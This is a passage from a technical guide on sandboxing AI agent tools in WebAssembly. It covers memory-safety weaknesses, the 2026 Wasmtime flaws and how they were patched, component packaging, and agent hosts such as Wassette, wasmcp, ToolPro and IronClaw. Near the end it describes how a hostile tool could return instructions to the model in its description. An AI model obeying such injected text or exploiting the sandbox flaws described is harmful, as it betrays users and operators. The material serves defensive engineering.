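None of these checks protects the guest's data from the guest's own bugs. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) distinguishes between protecting the host from malicious WebAssembly code and protecting a benign WebAssembly program from malicious input. It found the second kind of protection surprisingly weak. Some bugs that modern compilers make hard to exploit in native programs were easy to exploit in WebAssembly.

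The main reason is that linear memory is one block of writable bytes. C programs often need the address of a local variable, which WebAssembly's protected stack cannot provide, so compilers create a second stack inside linear memory. It sits next to the program's constants and its heap, the area for longer-lived data. Lehmann and colleagues found that about a third of the functions in the programs they measured used this unprotected stack.

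In a native program, a buffer overflow on the stack usually overwrites a canary, a secret value that the program checks before a function returns. A longer overflow may reach an unmapped page and crash the program. The WebAssembly compilers in the study inserted no canaries, and linear memory has no unmapped pages between its parts. An overflow could therefore silently change other functions' variables and continue into the heap. It could also change text that the programmer had declared constant, because linear memory has no read-only areas. The layout was the same on every run, so an attacker knew in advance where everything was.

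Checks on indirect calls give only partial protection. An attacker who changes a table position stored in memory can make the program call a different function, as long as that function has the expected type. In the programs studied, indirect calls could reach about half of all functions.

Lehmann and colleagues built complete attacks for three kinds of host. In a browser, a malicious image exploited a known bug in the libpng image library and inserted a script into the web page. In Node.js, an overflow redirected a call so that the program ran the attacker's shell command. In Wasmtime, an overflow changed text constants, and the program then wrote the attacker's chosen content to a file the attacker had chosen. Each attack misused a function that the host had given to the program, and none broke out of the sandbox.

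A malicious PDF could do the same to the invoice tool if the tool's PDF library were written in C and had an overflow. It could falsify the total or make the tool send the contents of other invoices to the exchange-rate site. It could not read the user's SSH keys or contact any other site, because the tool has no permission to do either. If the host had also granted write access to the invoice folder, the attacker could overwrite the invoices. The bug may be easier to exploit than it would be in a native tool, but the attacker would gain much less from it.

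The browser engineer Andy Wingo replied in *On "binary security of webassembly"* (wingolog, 2020) that developers should not ship memory-unsafe programs, or should at least withhold dangerous functions from them. Wingo called safe Rust a comprehensive fix for such bugs, but accepted that protections such as read-only data would still be worth adding for C and C++. This is good advice for new tools, but many agent tools depend on established C libraries for PDFs, images and compression. Developers who use these libraries need a way to limit the damage from bugs in them.

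### Splitting a program into small instances

An overflow cannot affect memory outside the instance where it happens, so a developer can put the riskiest code in its own instance and give that instance as little authority as possible. This is practical because Haas and colleagues designed WebAssembly to run many instances with separate memories in one process.

The invoice tool divides into three instances. The first is the parser, which receives the bytes of one invoice, returns an amount and a currency, and needs no imports. The second fetches exchange rates and has network access, but it receives only currency codes. The third reads the folder, passes each invoice to the parser and adds up the results. It has no network access.

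When the parser runs in its own instance, a malicious PDF can still falsify an amount, but it cannot change the exchange-rate site's URL, because the URL is stored in a different memory. If the host also creates a new parser instance for each invoice, a malicious file cannot affect the invoices that follow it.

Splitting the tool requires the host to copy data between the instances and the developer to define an interface for each one. Three memories also take up about 12 GiB of address space under Wasmtime's defaults, though this matters only to a host that runs thousands of tools. Separating the invoice tool's parser is clearly worthwhile because it handles hostile files. Moving the exchange-rate code out as well helps less, but it ensures that no instance can access both the invoices and the network.

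The instances must also have separate memories. Core WebAssembly lets one module import another's exported memory, and an overflow in either can then damage both. Components do not allow this. Each part must also treat the others' results as untrusted. Yee and colleagues made the same point about a photo application in Native Client, whose storage service had to check every request from the image library. The code that adds the amounts should reject a negative amount or an unknown currency, but such checks will not catch a wrong amount that looks plausible.

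Splitting a program works less well when one large library needs all of the program's authority. For example, a browser engine is hard to divide without rewriting it because it reads hostile pages, stores files and contacts many sites.

### What WebAssembly inherits and what it adds

WebAssembly inherits most of its confinement mechanism from software fault isolation, which already had guard pages, checks at load time and a fixed set of exits to trusted code in 1993. By default, WebAssembly confines reads as well as writes, although speculative execution can still leak data. Confining reads is essential for agent tools because a tool that could read its host's memory could steal the keys that the sandbox is meant to protect.

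WebAssembly also adds portability, typed functions and a formal definition. For tool reviewers, the most useful addition is probably the list of imports. Native Client gave all modules much the same services, whereas a WebAssembly host can give each instance different ones. This brings fault isolation close to object capabilities, but only at the boundary of an instance. Code inside the instance can use any number as a pointer and so reach any byte of linear memory. Wingo therefore describes a C pointer as a capability to the whole of that memory.

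Native Client checked the finished machine code with a small, independent validator of a few hundred statements, which users had to trust along with the software that served the module's requests. WebAssembly has no such check, so its users have to trust an optimising compiler, which is far larger and changes often. This is a reasonable trade-off for most tools, because the same module runs on any processor and the runtime's developers can fix a compiler bug for every tool at once. The protection depends on how carefully they test the compiler and how quickly hosts install their fixes.

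## Choosing a runtime and keeping it patched

All WebAssembly runtimes enforce the same confinement rules, but each has its own compiler, host code and maintainers. A flaw in the compiler or host code can let a guest escape the sandbox. Wasmtime's developers fixed two such flaws in April 2026 and several more by December. Choosing a runtime therefore also means relying on its maintainers to find and fix these flaws.

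### The main runtimes

The Bytecode Alliance, a non-profit organisation, maintains Wasmtime and the WebAssembly Micro Runtime (WAMR), which is small enough for embedded devices. Wasmer comes from a company of the same name. wazero is a library for Go programs. Browser engines such as V8, which Chrome and Node.js use, run WebAssembly alongside JavaScript.

| Runtime | Main trusted code | How it runs a guest | WASI support | Security process |
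|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasmtime | Rust runtime and its compilers | Optimising or single-pass compiler, or interpreter | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | Advance notice of fixes, two years' support for some versions |
| Wasmer | Rust runtime and a choice of compilers | Optimising or single-pass compiler | Mainly 0.1 and WASIX | Fixes from the company behind it |
| WAMR | C runtime, plus LLVM for compiled code | Interpreter or compiler | Mainly 0.1 | Public advisories, fixes in new releases |
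| wazero | Go runtime and its own compiler | Optimising compiler or interpreter | 0.1 | Small open-source team, fixes in new releases |
| V8 | Large C++ engine that also runs JavaScript | Single-pass compiler, then optimising compiler | None in the engine; Node.js adds 0.1 | Dedicated security team, bug bounties, frequent updates |

Rust and Go prevent most memory errors in a runtime's own code, though they cannot stop its compiler from producing wrong machine code. WAMR is written in C, which lacks this protection against memory errors. stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance Bytecodealliance* lists three WAMR flaws from November 2026. In one, a malformed module could make the loader write past the end of a buffer before any guest code ran. In another, a WASI function checked that the guest had room for one result and then wrote several. Version 2.4.5 fixes all three.

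Browser engines attract more attackers and security researchers than any other runtime. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, Manfred Paul broke into Chrome through a flaw in how V8 handles WebAssembly types. Chrome runs web pages in processes with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over V8 still has to get past the operating system's protection. Node.js, which also uses V8, normally runs with all the user's privileges, and its documentation warns developers not to rely on its WASI module for untrusted code.

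The invoice tool is a component, so Wasmtime is the natural choice. wazero needs no C libraries, so it suits a Go program that runs plain modules. V8 makes sense when the host is already a browser or a Node.js program. A short list of published flaws is a poor reason to prefer a runtime, since it may only mean that few people have looked for more.

### Compilers and interpreters

An optimising compiler such as Cranelift, Wasmtime's default, converts each function into an intermediate form. It then removes repeated calculations, keeps frequently used values in processor registers and combines operations into single machine instructions where it can. In the invoice tool, for example, it can merge the calculation of a record's address with the load of the total. This makes the code fast, but a bug in any of these steps can produce a wrong address.

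A single-pass compiler, such as Winch in Wasmtime, reads the bytecode once, generating machine code as it goes. Short scripts start sooner, but the code runs more slowly. Compile time grows roughly in proportion to module size, so a small hostile module cannot tie up the compiler for long. Winch had twice as many flaws as Cranelift in the April audit despite its simpler design, probably because it is newer and fewer production systems depend on it.

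An interpreter executes instructions without compiling them to machine code, which usually makes it many times slower than running compiled code. However, its memory accesses go through a few routines that a reviewer can check closely. If the interpreter is written in a memory-safe language, a bug in it will usually stop the program instead of corrupting the host. wazero's interpreter is a good choice for a small untrusted script that runs only once. Wasmtime's interpreter, Pulley, offers less of this protection because it trusts the code that Cranelift generates for it.

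The invoice tool should use the optimising compiler. The host can compile it once and then run it on thousands of invoices.

### The April 2026 audit

In spring 2026, developers from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California San Diego spent three weeks using language-model agents to search Wasmtime for flaws, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026). The agents examined the code for different processors and compilers, then tried to confirm each suspected flaw by writing a program that triggered it. They focused on the two compilers and the parts of the runtime that use unsafe Rust, where the language does not guarantee memory safety.

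The search led to 11 security advisories. The agents found less after the first week and no new security flaws after the second. A twelfth advisory covered a minor flaw a user found in ordinary use. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) gave three days' notice of the fixes. The 12 advisories were three times as many as in all of 2025, and the two critical ones doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history.

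| Part of Wasmtime | Flaws the agents found | Highest severity | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winch | 4 | Critical | Wrong assumptions about register contents and tables |
| Cranelift | 2 | Critical | A wrong address on ARM64 and an oversized read on x86-64 |
| Component Model code | 4 | Moderate | Three errors in converting text and one in reading flags |
| Pooling allocator | 1 | Low | Failure to restore memory protection before reuse |

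The critical Cranelift flaw affected only ARM64, the processor type in most phones and many cloud servers. Cranelift calculated the wrong address for certain accesses to a 64-bit memory, which could let the guest bypass the bounds check and read or write the host's memory. *Wasmtime*, an advisory from the Julia programming language project (JuliaLang), describes hosts as safe if they kept Wasmtime's default protection against Spectre, a family of attacks that leak data through speculative execution. PT Security's *PT-2026-31688 · Bytecode Alliance · Wasmtime* (2026) adds that turning off fault handling is also risky. Operators who had changed either setting should have treated their hosts as exposed.

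Wasmtime allows 64-bit memories by default, and a module's author decides whether to use one. A host with a risky setting could therefore be exposed even if none of its legitimate tools need more than 4 GiB.

The critical Winch flaw came from an assumption that the upper half of a 64-bit register was empty when the register held a 32-bit offset. If the upper half was not empty, the guest could access memory outside the sandbox, even if the host had set up guard pages. The flaw affected only hosts that had chosen Winch over the default compiler. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1361* mentions a working demonstration on ARM64 but describes the danger on x86-64 as theoretical.

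Neither critical flaw affected Cranelift on x86-64, the combination that most production systems have used. However, ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for wasmtime in cargo* lists an older critical flaw from 2023 that let a guest read and write outside its memory on x86-64.

Guard pages reduced the harm from one of the text-conversion errors. When one component passes text to another, the receiving component reserves space and gives the host its location. Wasmtime did not check this location, so a malicious component could make the host write to an address up to 4 GiB past the start of the component's memory. Under the default settings, the write would hit an inaccessible guard page and stop the whole process. On a host that had reserved less memory and removed the guard pages, it could overwrite the host's data or another guest's memory, according to stack.watch's *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance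 Wasmtime*.

The pooling allocator reuses memory from finished instances. Its flaw let a new guest read data left by an earlier one, but only if the host had changed several default settings. In the x86-64 flaw, Cranelift read 16 bytes where it needed 8. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34944*, the extra bytes were never visible to the guest, but the read could crash the host under unusual settings.

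Some of these mistakes were ordinary maintenance errors. Developers had changed the way compiled code refers to tables but forgotten to update Winch, so a valid module could crash the host (Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34946*). Wasmtime's fuzzing also had gaps. Developers had fuzzed the transfer of valid text between components, but not invalid text. Neither compiler had continuous fuzzing on ARM64, because the Google service that Wasmtime relies on has no ARM64 machines.

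### Why formal verification missed the Cranelift flaw

Researchers had formally verified the rules Cranelift uses to choose machine instructions. For each rule, a verifier checks that the chosen instructions give the same result as the original operation for every possible input. The verifier works on a mathematical model of the rules. Wasmtime 32.0.0 changed some of the rules and introduced the ARM64 flaw, but nobody updated the model, so its proofs still applied to the old rules, which the compiler no longer used.

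When the researchers updated the model after the audit, the verifier flagged the same flaw the agents had found, so the method could have caught the mistake before release. In response, the Bytecode Alliance plans to move the verification into Wasmtime's repository and run it on every change to the rules.

Another approach is to check the machine code after compilation, as Native Client did. VeriWasm, which Johnson and colleagues published in 2021, disassembles a compiled module and works out what values each register can hold. It accepts the module only if every memory access and jump stays within the permitted limits. If a compiler bug produces code that could escape the sandbox, VeriWasm rejects the module. Johnson and colleagues proved that this method is sound, and the cloud company Fastly deployed it.

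The guarantee still depends on a correct disassembler and on a host that uses the memory layout VeriWasm requires. VeriWasm also handles only x86-64 code from Lucet, a Cranelift-based runtime that the Bytecode Alliance has retired. VeriWasm could not have checked the ARM64 code in which the April flaw occurred.

vWasm, which Bosamiya, Lim and Parno published in 2022, is a compiler with a computer-checked proof that every module it compiles stays inside its sandbox. The proof does not establish that the module calculates the right answers. It assumes that the authors' model of an x86-64 processor is accurate and that the proof tools and host functions are correct. The same work includes rWasm, which translates WebAssembly into safe Rust and leaves the Rust compiler to enforce the confinement. rWasm produces faster code than vWasm, but its users have to trust the Rust compiler.

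A perfect compiler would have prevented only six of the 11 flaws the agents found. The other five were in code for components and memory management, which VeriWasm and vWasm do not verify. A developer who wants components and current WASI support has to rely on testing and fast patching.

### Flaws reported after April

By 13 November 2026, stack.watch had recorded 62 Wasmtime flaws for the year, compared with three in 2025. Four came before the April release, 12 with it and 46 afterwards, nearly all in October and November. More than half of the later flaws could crash the host, exhaust its memory or evade a limit on running time. Many others were in the host code for files and HTTP. Three were critical.

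Two of these critical flaws were in Cranelift, and Wasmtime's maintainers rated both 9.9 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026). One affected all processors. In a very large function, the numbers Cranelift uses to identify intermediate values could overflow the limited space it packs them into, and the compiled code might then use the wrong values. The other affected only ARM64, where a very large table of branches could send the program to the wrong place. The maintainers had reported no attacks by 26 October.

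The third was in the component code, where a callback of the wrong type could overwrite about 16 KB of the host's stack, including return addresses.

Another critical flaw in Cranelift followed on 4 December. OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) describes jump distances that could overflow at the ends of their ranges.

The versions that the agents searched in April already contained the December flaw and the October ARM64 flaw. A week without new results therefore showed only that those agents, with the models and prompts of the time, had stopped finding flaws. It was little evidence of how many remained in the compiler.

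Better searching for flaws explains the April results well, though the surge in reports could also mean that Wasmtime is a weak sandbox. The critical Winch flaw had existed since version 25 and the Cranelift flaw since version 32, and the project's usual tests and reviews had missed both. Fixing them made Wasmtime safer than it had been in March.

Better searching does not explain all 46 of the later flaws. Half of them affect only Wasmtime 46 or newer, according to the version ranges in stack.watch's records, and most of that half came from new features. Wasmtime's developers released version 46 after the audit and turned on WASI 0.3 in it by default.

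Wasmtime is probably no weaker than other runtimes of similar size, and its maintainers are unusually open about its flaws. But its users had less protection than they believed, and attackers can run the same kind of search. Anyone who runs untrusted modules should expect more sandbox escapes and plan for them.

### A patching procedure

The first step is to run a supported version. Wasmtime supports every twelfth release for two years and the others for two months. In October, The Hacker News listed 36, 48, 49 and 50 as the supported versions. Version 24 had lost support in August and received no fix for October's Cranelift flaws. The December fixes are in 36.0.24, 48.0.11, 50.0.4 and 51.0.1.

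For most hosts, version 48 is the sensible choice because it has long-term support and includes WASI 0.3. A host that needs only WASI 0.2 can stay on version 36. Twenty of the 46 later flaws affected that version. Older code is not always safer, since the October flaw that affected all processors was present in version 36 but not in version 43 or later.

The developer then has to find every copy of the runtime. Wasmtime is a library that developers usually build into a larger program, such as Microsoft's Wassette, so updating the system's Wasmtime package does not fix the copy inside that program. Packages can also be slow to change. Debian's *TEMP-0000000-72DB32* lists the Wasmtime 26.0.1 package in trixie, a stable release, as vulnerable. OSV's *JLSEC-2026-1360* (2026) shows that the Julia project published its advisory for the April Cranelift flaw on 21 August, more than four months after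 the fix.

Next, the host should turn off features that its tools do not use. For the invoice tool, these include 64-bit memories, exceptions and garbage collection, as well as asynchronous components if the tool uses WASI 0.2. Spectre protection, fault handling and guard pages should stay on. The host should also limit module size, because the October Cranelift flaws needed unusually large functions or branch tables. It still needs the fixes, because the invoice tool's PDF library may be large and the limit may have to be high enough to allow it.

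Hosts need to update their runtime quickly. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-02-24* (Crichton, 2026) gave users six days' notice, but *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* gave them only one. A host that accepts modules from strangers should aim to install a critical fix within a day of release. If it can't, it should stop accepting new modules until it has updated, because an attacker must get the vulnerable version to compile their own module. A company that runs only its own reviewed tools can reasonably take a few days.

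If the host stores compiled machine code, that code may still contain the old compiler's errors after a runtime update. The host must delete it, recompile every module and restart any running instances.

The project's security mailing list is a better source of warnings than a single database. In mid-November, ecosyste.ms listed only five advisories from after April for Wasmtime's main package, while stack.watch had 46 records. Dates in these databases can also mislead. For example, stack.watch dates one serious file-access flaw to 22 October, although the fix had reached version 24, whose support ended in August.

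Finally, the host needs a second barrier to contain any escape that happens before the flaw is fixed. The microVM software Firecracker is a useful model. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) explains that a small program called the jailer sets up a restricted file system, a separate user account and resource limits. The jailer then drops its privileges and starts Firecracker inside these restrictions, so an attacker who escapes the virtual machine controls only an unprivileged process. On ARM64, the jailer had a flaw that meant it could follow a misleading link and change the wrong file while it still had full privileges.

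A virtual machine is a stronger second barrier, but it can fail too. In October 2026, the head of the hosting company Vercel confirmed a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the Linux virtualisation layer that Firecracker depends on. The researcher who found it reported gaining full control of the host from inside a virtual machine (Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026)). With WebAssembly inside the virtual machine, an attacker would need an exploitable flaw in each layer.

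On a personal computer, the invoice tool's runtime can have its own process, under a separate account that can read the invoice folder and contact the exchange-rate site. A malicious module that escaped the sandbox through a bug in Cranelift could still steal invoices, but the operating system would stop it from reading the user's SSH keys.

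## Packaging a tool as a component and offering it to an agent

Once the host has a patched runtime, the developer can turn the invoice tool into a component. The developer starts by writing a short WIT file, and language tools use it to generate most of the code that handles arguments and results. A host such as Wassette can then use the interface description in the finished binary to present the tool to an agent.

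### The invoice tool's interface

This file describes a version of the invoice tool that adds up one month's invoices:

```wit
package example:invoices@0.1.0;

world invoice-tool {
    import wasi:filesystem/preopens@0.2.0;
    import wasi:http/outgoing-handler@0.2.0;

    record summary {
        cents: u64,
        invoices: u32,
    }

    /// Adds up one month's invoices, in euro cents.
    export total: func(month: string) -> result<summary, string>;
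}
```

The first line gives the publisher's namespace, the package name and its version. The `world` block lists everything that passes between the tool and its host.

The two `import` lines list the interfaces the tool needs from the host. `preopens` gives it the folders that the host has opened for it, and `outgoing-handler` lets it send HTTP requests. The host limits folder access and HTTP requests separately.

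The `record` defines a result with two named fields, the total in cents (64 bits) and the number of invoices (32 bits). Both are whole numbers that cannot be negative. Counting in cents avoids the rounding errors of decimal fractions. The line with three slashes is a comment for human readers.

The `export` line declares one function, `total`. It takes text such as "2026-11" and returns either a summary or an error message.

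A binding generator then translates these types into the developer's language. In Microsoft's guides for Wassette, `result` becomes Rust's `Result` type, or a value and an error in Go. If a Rust function does not match the WIT file, the program does not compile.

### Reading the imports before running the tool

A reviewer should read the world from the compiled component, because the publisher's WIT file may not match the component. The command `wasm-tools component wit invoice.wasm` prints the world without running the tool's code.

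The printed list of imports is longer than the one the developer wrote, because some WASI interfaces depend on others and standard libraries add more imports. For example, WASI's file interface uses a date type from the clock interface, and its HTTP interface uses streams.

| Import | What the tool can request | Expected in the invoice tool |
|---|---|---|
| `wasi:filesystem` | Files in folders the host has opened | Yes |
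| `wasi:http/outgoing-handler` | HTTP requests to other machines | Yes |
| `wasi:clocks`, `wasi:io` | The time, and streams of data | Yes, because files and HTTP depend on them |
| `wasi:cli/environment` | Environment variables, which often contain keys | Often, but the host can supply none |
| `wasi:sockets` | Raw network connections | No |
| Anything outside `wasi:` | Whatever the host's own function does | No |

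An unexpected import is a reason to question the publisher, but it does not prove malice. For example, a component that contains a language interpreter may import interfaces that the tool itself never uses. The last row of the table needs the most care, because it is hard to tell from a custom function's name what the host's code does.

Comparing the lists of two versions is a quick way to check an update, though it would not have caught the extra line in `postmark-mcp`.

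### How a call crosses between components

Suppose the developer has put the PDF parser in its own component. The main component sends it an 80,000-byte invoice and gets back an amount and a currency. The two components share no memory, so the runtime copies the data according to the component model's calling convention.

The main component calls `parse` with two numbers, the invoice's position in the main component's memory and the invoice's length. The runtime checks that this range lies inside that memory. It then requests 80,000 bytes by calling `cabi_realloc`, an allocation function that the parser exports, which returns a position in the parser's memory. The runtime checks that position too, copies the bytes there and calls the parser's function with the new position. One of the text-conversion flaws found in the April audit of Wasmtime was a failure to check this second position.

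The result comes back in the same way. If the currency is "USD", the runtime calls the main component's allocation function for three bytes, checks that the parser supplied valid text and copies it. It then lets the parser free its copy. Neither component ever receives an address it could use in the other's memory.

A hostile parser triggers a trap if it returns invalid text or a position outside its memory, but a false amount in the right form passes every check.

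According to Gregory, the allocation callback fragments memory over time, handles failed large allocations poorly, and makes custom memory managers hard to use. A list of 1,000 supplier names needs 1,001 allocations, one for the list and one for each name.

The planned replacement lets the receiver control when and where to copy a value. The called component returns a handle, a number that stands for the value. When the caller needs the value, it passes an address in its own memory to a built-in function, which writes the value there. The compiler can turn this function into a few instructions inside the caller. A component that only passes an invoice along could forward the handle without copying the contents, and a caller that does not need the value could drop the handle.

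This scheme would also move some of the text conversion out of the runtime and into the guest, which would improve security because a conversion mistake inside a guest would harm only that guest. The designers plan to introduce the scheme as an option in a 0.3 release and make it the default in Component Model 1.0, with an adapter for older components. The scheme depends partly on LLVM, the compiler framework used by Rust and many C compilers, which does not yet support functions with several return values in the required form.

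### Asynchronous calls and streams

In WASI 0.2, an operation that had to wait often needed one function to start it, another to subscribe to a signal and a third to collect the result. WASI 0.3 needs only one function, which the developer marks `async`. The invoice tool's export would become `total: async func(month: string)`, with the same result type. The host could then run other work while the tool waited for exchange rates.

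Version 0.3 also adds streams and futures to the calling convention itself. A stream delivers a series of values, and a future delivers one value later. The main component could stream a large PDF to the parser in pieces, so the parser would not need to hold the whole file in memory at once. A component that passes a stream to another component gives up ownership of it, so it can no longer read from the stream.

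Hayes and Wuyts describe a flaw in 0.2, where a program learned how a stream had ended only if it kept reading. If it stopped early, it could not distinguish an ordinary close from an error. Under 0.3, reading a file returns a stream and a future that holds the final outcome. The invoice tool should check that future before it accepts an amount, because a disk error could otherwise leave it with a total from a partly read invoice.

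Reviewers will see different names in WASI 0.3 components. Outgoing HTTP requests go through the `client` interface, which the standard `service` world for HTTP servers imports automatically. A tool meant only to answer requests may therefore also be able to send them, unless its developer writes a narrower world or the host blocks the calls. Wassette's guides use WASI 0.2, so 0.2 is the practical choice for a tool that will run in Wassette.

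### How Wassette turns a component into a tool

Wassette can load components while it runs. The user gives the agent an address such as `oci://ghcr.io/yoshuawuyts/time:latest`, and the agent passes it to Wassette's `load-component` tool. The address points to an OCI registry, a type of server first used to distribute container images. Wassette downloads the component, compiles it with Wasmtime, reads its WIT description and registers each exported function as a tool. A new component starts with no access to files, hosts or environment variables.

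In Microsoft's demonstration, Copilot prompted the user to confirm the address before loading anything. The agent's software showed that prompt, so a user who has turned on automatic approval may never see it. The prompt also appears before Wassette downloads the component, so the user approves an address without seeing the component's imports.

The word `latest` in the address is another weakness because the publisher can point it at a new file at any time. It is safer to download a fixed version, review its world and then load that local file. Publishers can also sign components, but a signature only identifies the signer, and the person behind `postmark-mcp` could have signed every version.

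When Microsoft introduced Wassette in August 2025, agents could not yet search for components in registries. The later documentation lists a `search-components` tool.

Microsoft's *Component Schemas and Structured Output* explains the translation into a tool description. A library called `component2json` converts every parameter and result into JSON Schema, a standard way to describe JSON data. For the invoice tool, the first part of the description would look like this:

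```json
{
  "name": "total",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "month": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["month"]
  }
}
```

If the function belonged to a named interface, the tool's name would also contain the package and the interface, as in `example_math_calculator_add_one`.

To call the tool, the agent sends `{"month": "2026-11"}`. Wassette converts the JSON into WIT values, creates a new instance with the component's current permissions and calls `total`. It then converts the answer back into JSON and puts it under the key `result`, so the agent's software can handle every tool's results in the same way. A successful call might return `{"result": {"ok": {"cents": 482350, "invoices": 37}}}`, and a failed one might return `{"result": {"err": "unknown currency"}}`.

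Each call gets a new instance, so nothing in the tool's memory survives until the next call. Microsoft's Rust guide includes a pattern for keeping a list in a global variable, but here that list would start empty on every call. A tool that needs to remember something has to write it to a file.

The translation also loses some precision because all WIT number types become JSON's single `number` type. The schema therefore allows −1 or 2.5 where the component accepts only whole, positive numbers, and the host has to catch such values when it converts the arguments.

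Large numbers can also lose precision. JavaScript and many other JSON readers represent whole numbers exactly only up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. One of Microsoft's examples returns times in nanoseconds. If these count from 1970, the current time is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, which such a reader rounds to the nearest 256 nanoseconds.

Tuples, which are groups of unnamed values, become fields called `val0` and `val1`. The description therefore stays the same if the developer reorders the values, which Microsoft presents as an advantage. This is a hazard for users, because if an update swapped a start time and an end time, the agent would go on reading `val0` as the start. Records with named fields, like `summary`, avoid this problem.

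### Whether Wassette is ready for production

Microsoft's statements are inconsistent about whether Wassette is ready for production. The FAQ describes it as "actively developed and used by Microsoft" and advises users to test it in their own environment. The project's front page, as reproduced in GitPedia's *Wassette* on 20 June 2026, still warned that the software was "not production ready yet". The latest release at that point was version 0.4.0, from 4 February. Good First Issue's *microsoft repositories* dates the last code change to 3 June.

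The warning deserves more weight than the FAQ. Version 0.4.0 came out two months before Wasmtime's April security fixes, so its prebuilt binary cannot include them. Users should treat Wassette as experimental and build it from source with a patched version of Wasmtime. Wassette accepts only components, so existing MCP servers need to be rewritten before they can run in it.

### Building the server itself from components

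Wassette is a native program that runs components. With wasmcp, a toolkit for Spin and other WebAssembly runtimes, the MCP server is itself a component. In *Build MCP Servers with Wasmcp and Spin*, McDonald (2025) combines a Rust component that adds and subtracts with a Python component that reverses text and converts it to capitals, producing a single file that offers four tools.

Wasmcp arranges the components in a chain. The first one handles the connection to the agent and passes each request to the next. Each component after that answers the requests it recognises and passes on the rest, and the last one returns an error for any request still unanswered. When the agent requests the list of tools, each component adds its own. Developers can insert components for logging or authorisation and reuse them in other servers.

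wasmcp also puts the code that parses the agent's messages inside the sandbox. In Wassette, that code and any bugs in it run in a process with the user's privileges. A wasmcp server also runs on any runtime that supports the WASI interfaces it imports, and McDonald reports that full servers can be smaller than 1 MB.

The disadvantage is that tools in one server share its permissions. In McDonald's example, the list of hosts the server may contact applies to the whole combined file, so if the invoice tool needed the exchange-rate site, a text tool in the same file that imported HTTP could contact it too. Wasmcp therefore suits tools from one team, while tools from strangers should run in separate servers with separate permissions.

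With wasmcp, developers write each tool's JSON Schema by hand, so the schema can stop matching the code. Wassette prevents this by generating the schema from the types. Wasmcp tools also receive their arguments as JSON text, so the WIT description is the same for every tool and a reviewer can't tell from it what a particular tool does.

### A program with one way out

ToolPro, the system from *Beyond Static Endpoints*, reduces the interface to a single function, `CALL`. The model writes a Rust program, typically about 70 lines long with four calls to the web service. Before compiling it, the server removes or rejects anything outside a small subset of Rust. Each `CALL` specifies an operation, its arguments and a label, READ or WRITE. The host checks the label against its own record of what the operation does.

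When a repaired program runs again, the host repeats each READ. Before each WRITE, it searches a log for an earlier call with the same operation and arguments. If the program crashed after sending three of ten payment reminders, the second run sends only the other seven. If the repair has changed the wording of a reminder that already went out, ToolPro stops using the log and goes back to one call at a time.

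The log does not prevent every repeated operation. If an operation that changes data is labelled READ, a second run repeats the change. A reminder could also go out twice if the host failed after sending it but before recording it. Some services accept a unique key with each request so that they can recognise repeats, and ToolPro includes this key where it can.

Writing and compiling a program takes time, so ToolPro first estimates whether it is worthwhile:

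time saved = (calls − 1) × (network round trip + model's decision time) − time to build the program

In a test with eight calls, ToolPro's own step-by-step mode took 14.5 seconds with a 1-millisecond round trip and 30.5 seconds with a 2-second one. The program mode took 15.5 and 17.5 seconds. The step-by-step mode waits for eight round trips and the program mode for one, which matches the measurements almost exactly. By the same arithmetic, the two modes would take the same time at a round trip of about 145 milliseconds. A program therefore saves little time when the service is nearby, unless the task needs many more calls.

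The gains were larger against an ordinary agent that planned every call separately. On three tasks with customer orders, ToolPro cut the average time from 30.2 to 17.9 seconds and raised the success rate from 60% to 93%. On a task that involved two services, the time fell from 52.7 to 24.5 seconds, the data sent by the client fell by 96%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 80%. Most tests had only five runs, so the rise from 20% to 80% probably means four successes instead of one.

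Results also depended on the model and the programming language. On one of the order tasks, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded every time, while a smaller Qwen model succeeded 80% of the time. Programs in Go took more than twice as long as those in Rust and succeeded half as often, partly because Go code was harder to compile to WebAssembly.

A single function is easy to log and check, but through `CALL` a program can request any operation the service offers, and the WRITE label covers both correcting an address and deleting an account. A host that copies this design should also restrict each task to the operations it needs. The reminders would need only to list invoices and send one fixed type of message.

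### Tools that bypass the sandbox

IronClaw, a personal AI assistant that emphasises security, has an interface that falls between these extremes. Its tools can import six functions: writing to a log, reading the time, reading a file from the workspace, sending an HTTP request, calling another tool and checking whether a secret exists. Each tool exports a function that runs it, one that returns its JSON Schema and one that returns a description for the model. According to IronClaw's *building tools*, each tool declares the permissions it needs in a separate file. A reviewer has to read that file too, because all tools use the same world.

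The description function passes text from untrusted code straight to the model, so a hostile tool could return instructions instead of a description. A host can reduce this risk by storing a description that a person has reviewed and ignoring later changes.

| System | What a component exports | Source of the tool description | Way out of the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassette | Ordinary typed functions | The WIT types | WASI, within each tool's permissions |
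| wasmcp | Functions that list and call tools | JSON written by the developer | WASI, with permissions for the whole server |
| ToolPro | A program for one task | The web service's own specifications | One call function |
| IronClaw | Functions that run and describe one tool | Text returned by the tool | Six host functions |

IronClaw runs these tools in Wasmtime, with a new instance for each call. The assistant also runs commands in a separate Docker sandbox and can use external MCP servers, whose tools run outside IronClaw's WebAssembly sandbox. IronClaw's security documentation assumes that the operator has chosen trustworthy server addresses.

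When installed as an IronClaw component, the invoice tool can read only workspace files and contact only approved hosts. Neither limit applies if the user connects the same tool as an ordinary local MCP server. Both versions appear to the model as tools with a name and a schema, and it may pick either one. If the operator has allowed sandboxed tools to call other tools, one of them might also reach the unconfined version that way.

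*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined IronClaw and three similar agents and found gaps that a tool sandbox does not close. All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's context. They also enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming messages, so an attacker who took over that code could bypass the restrictions.

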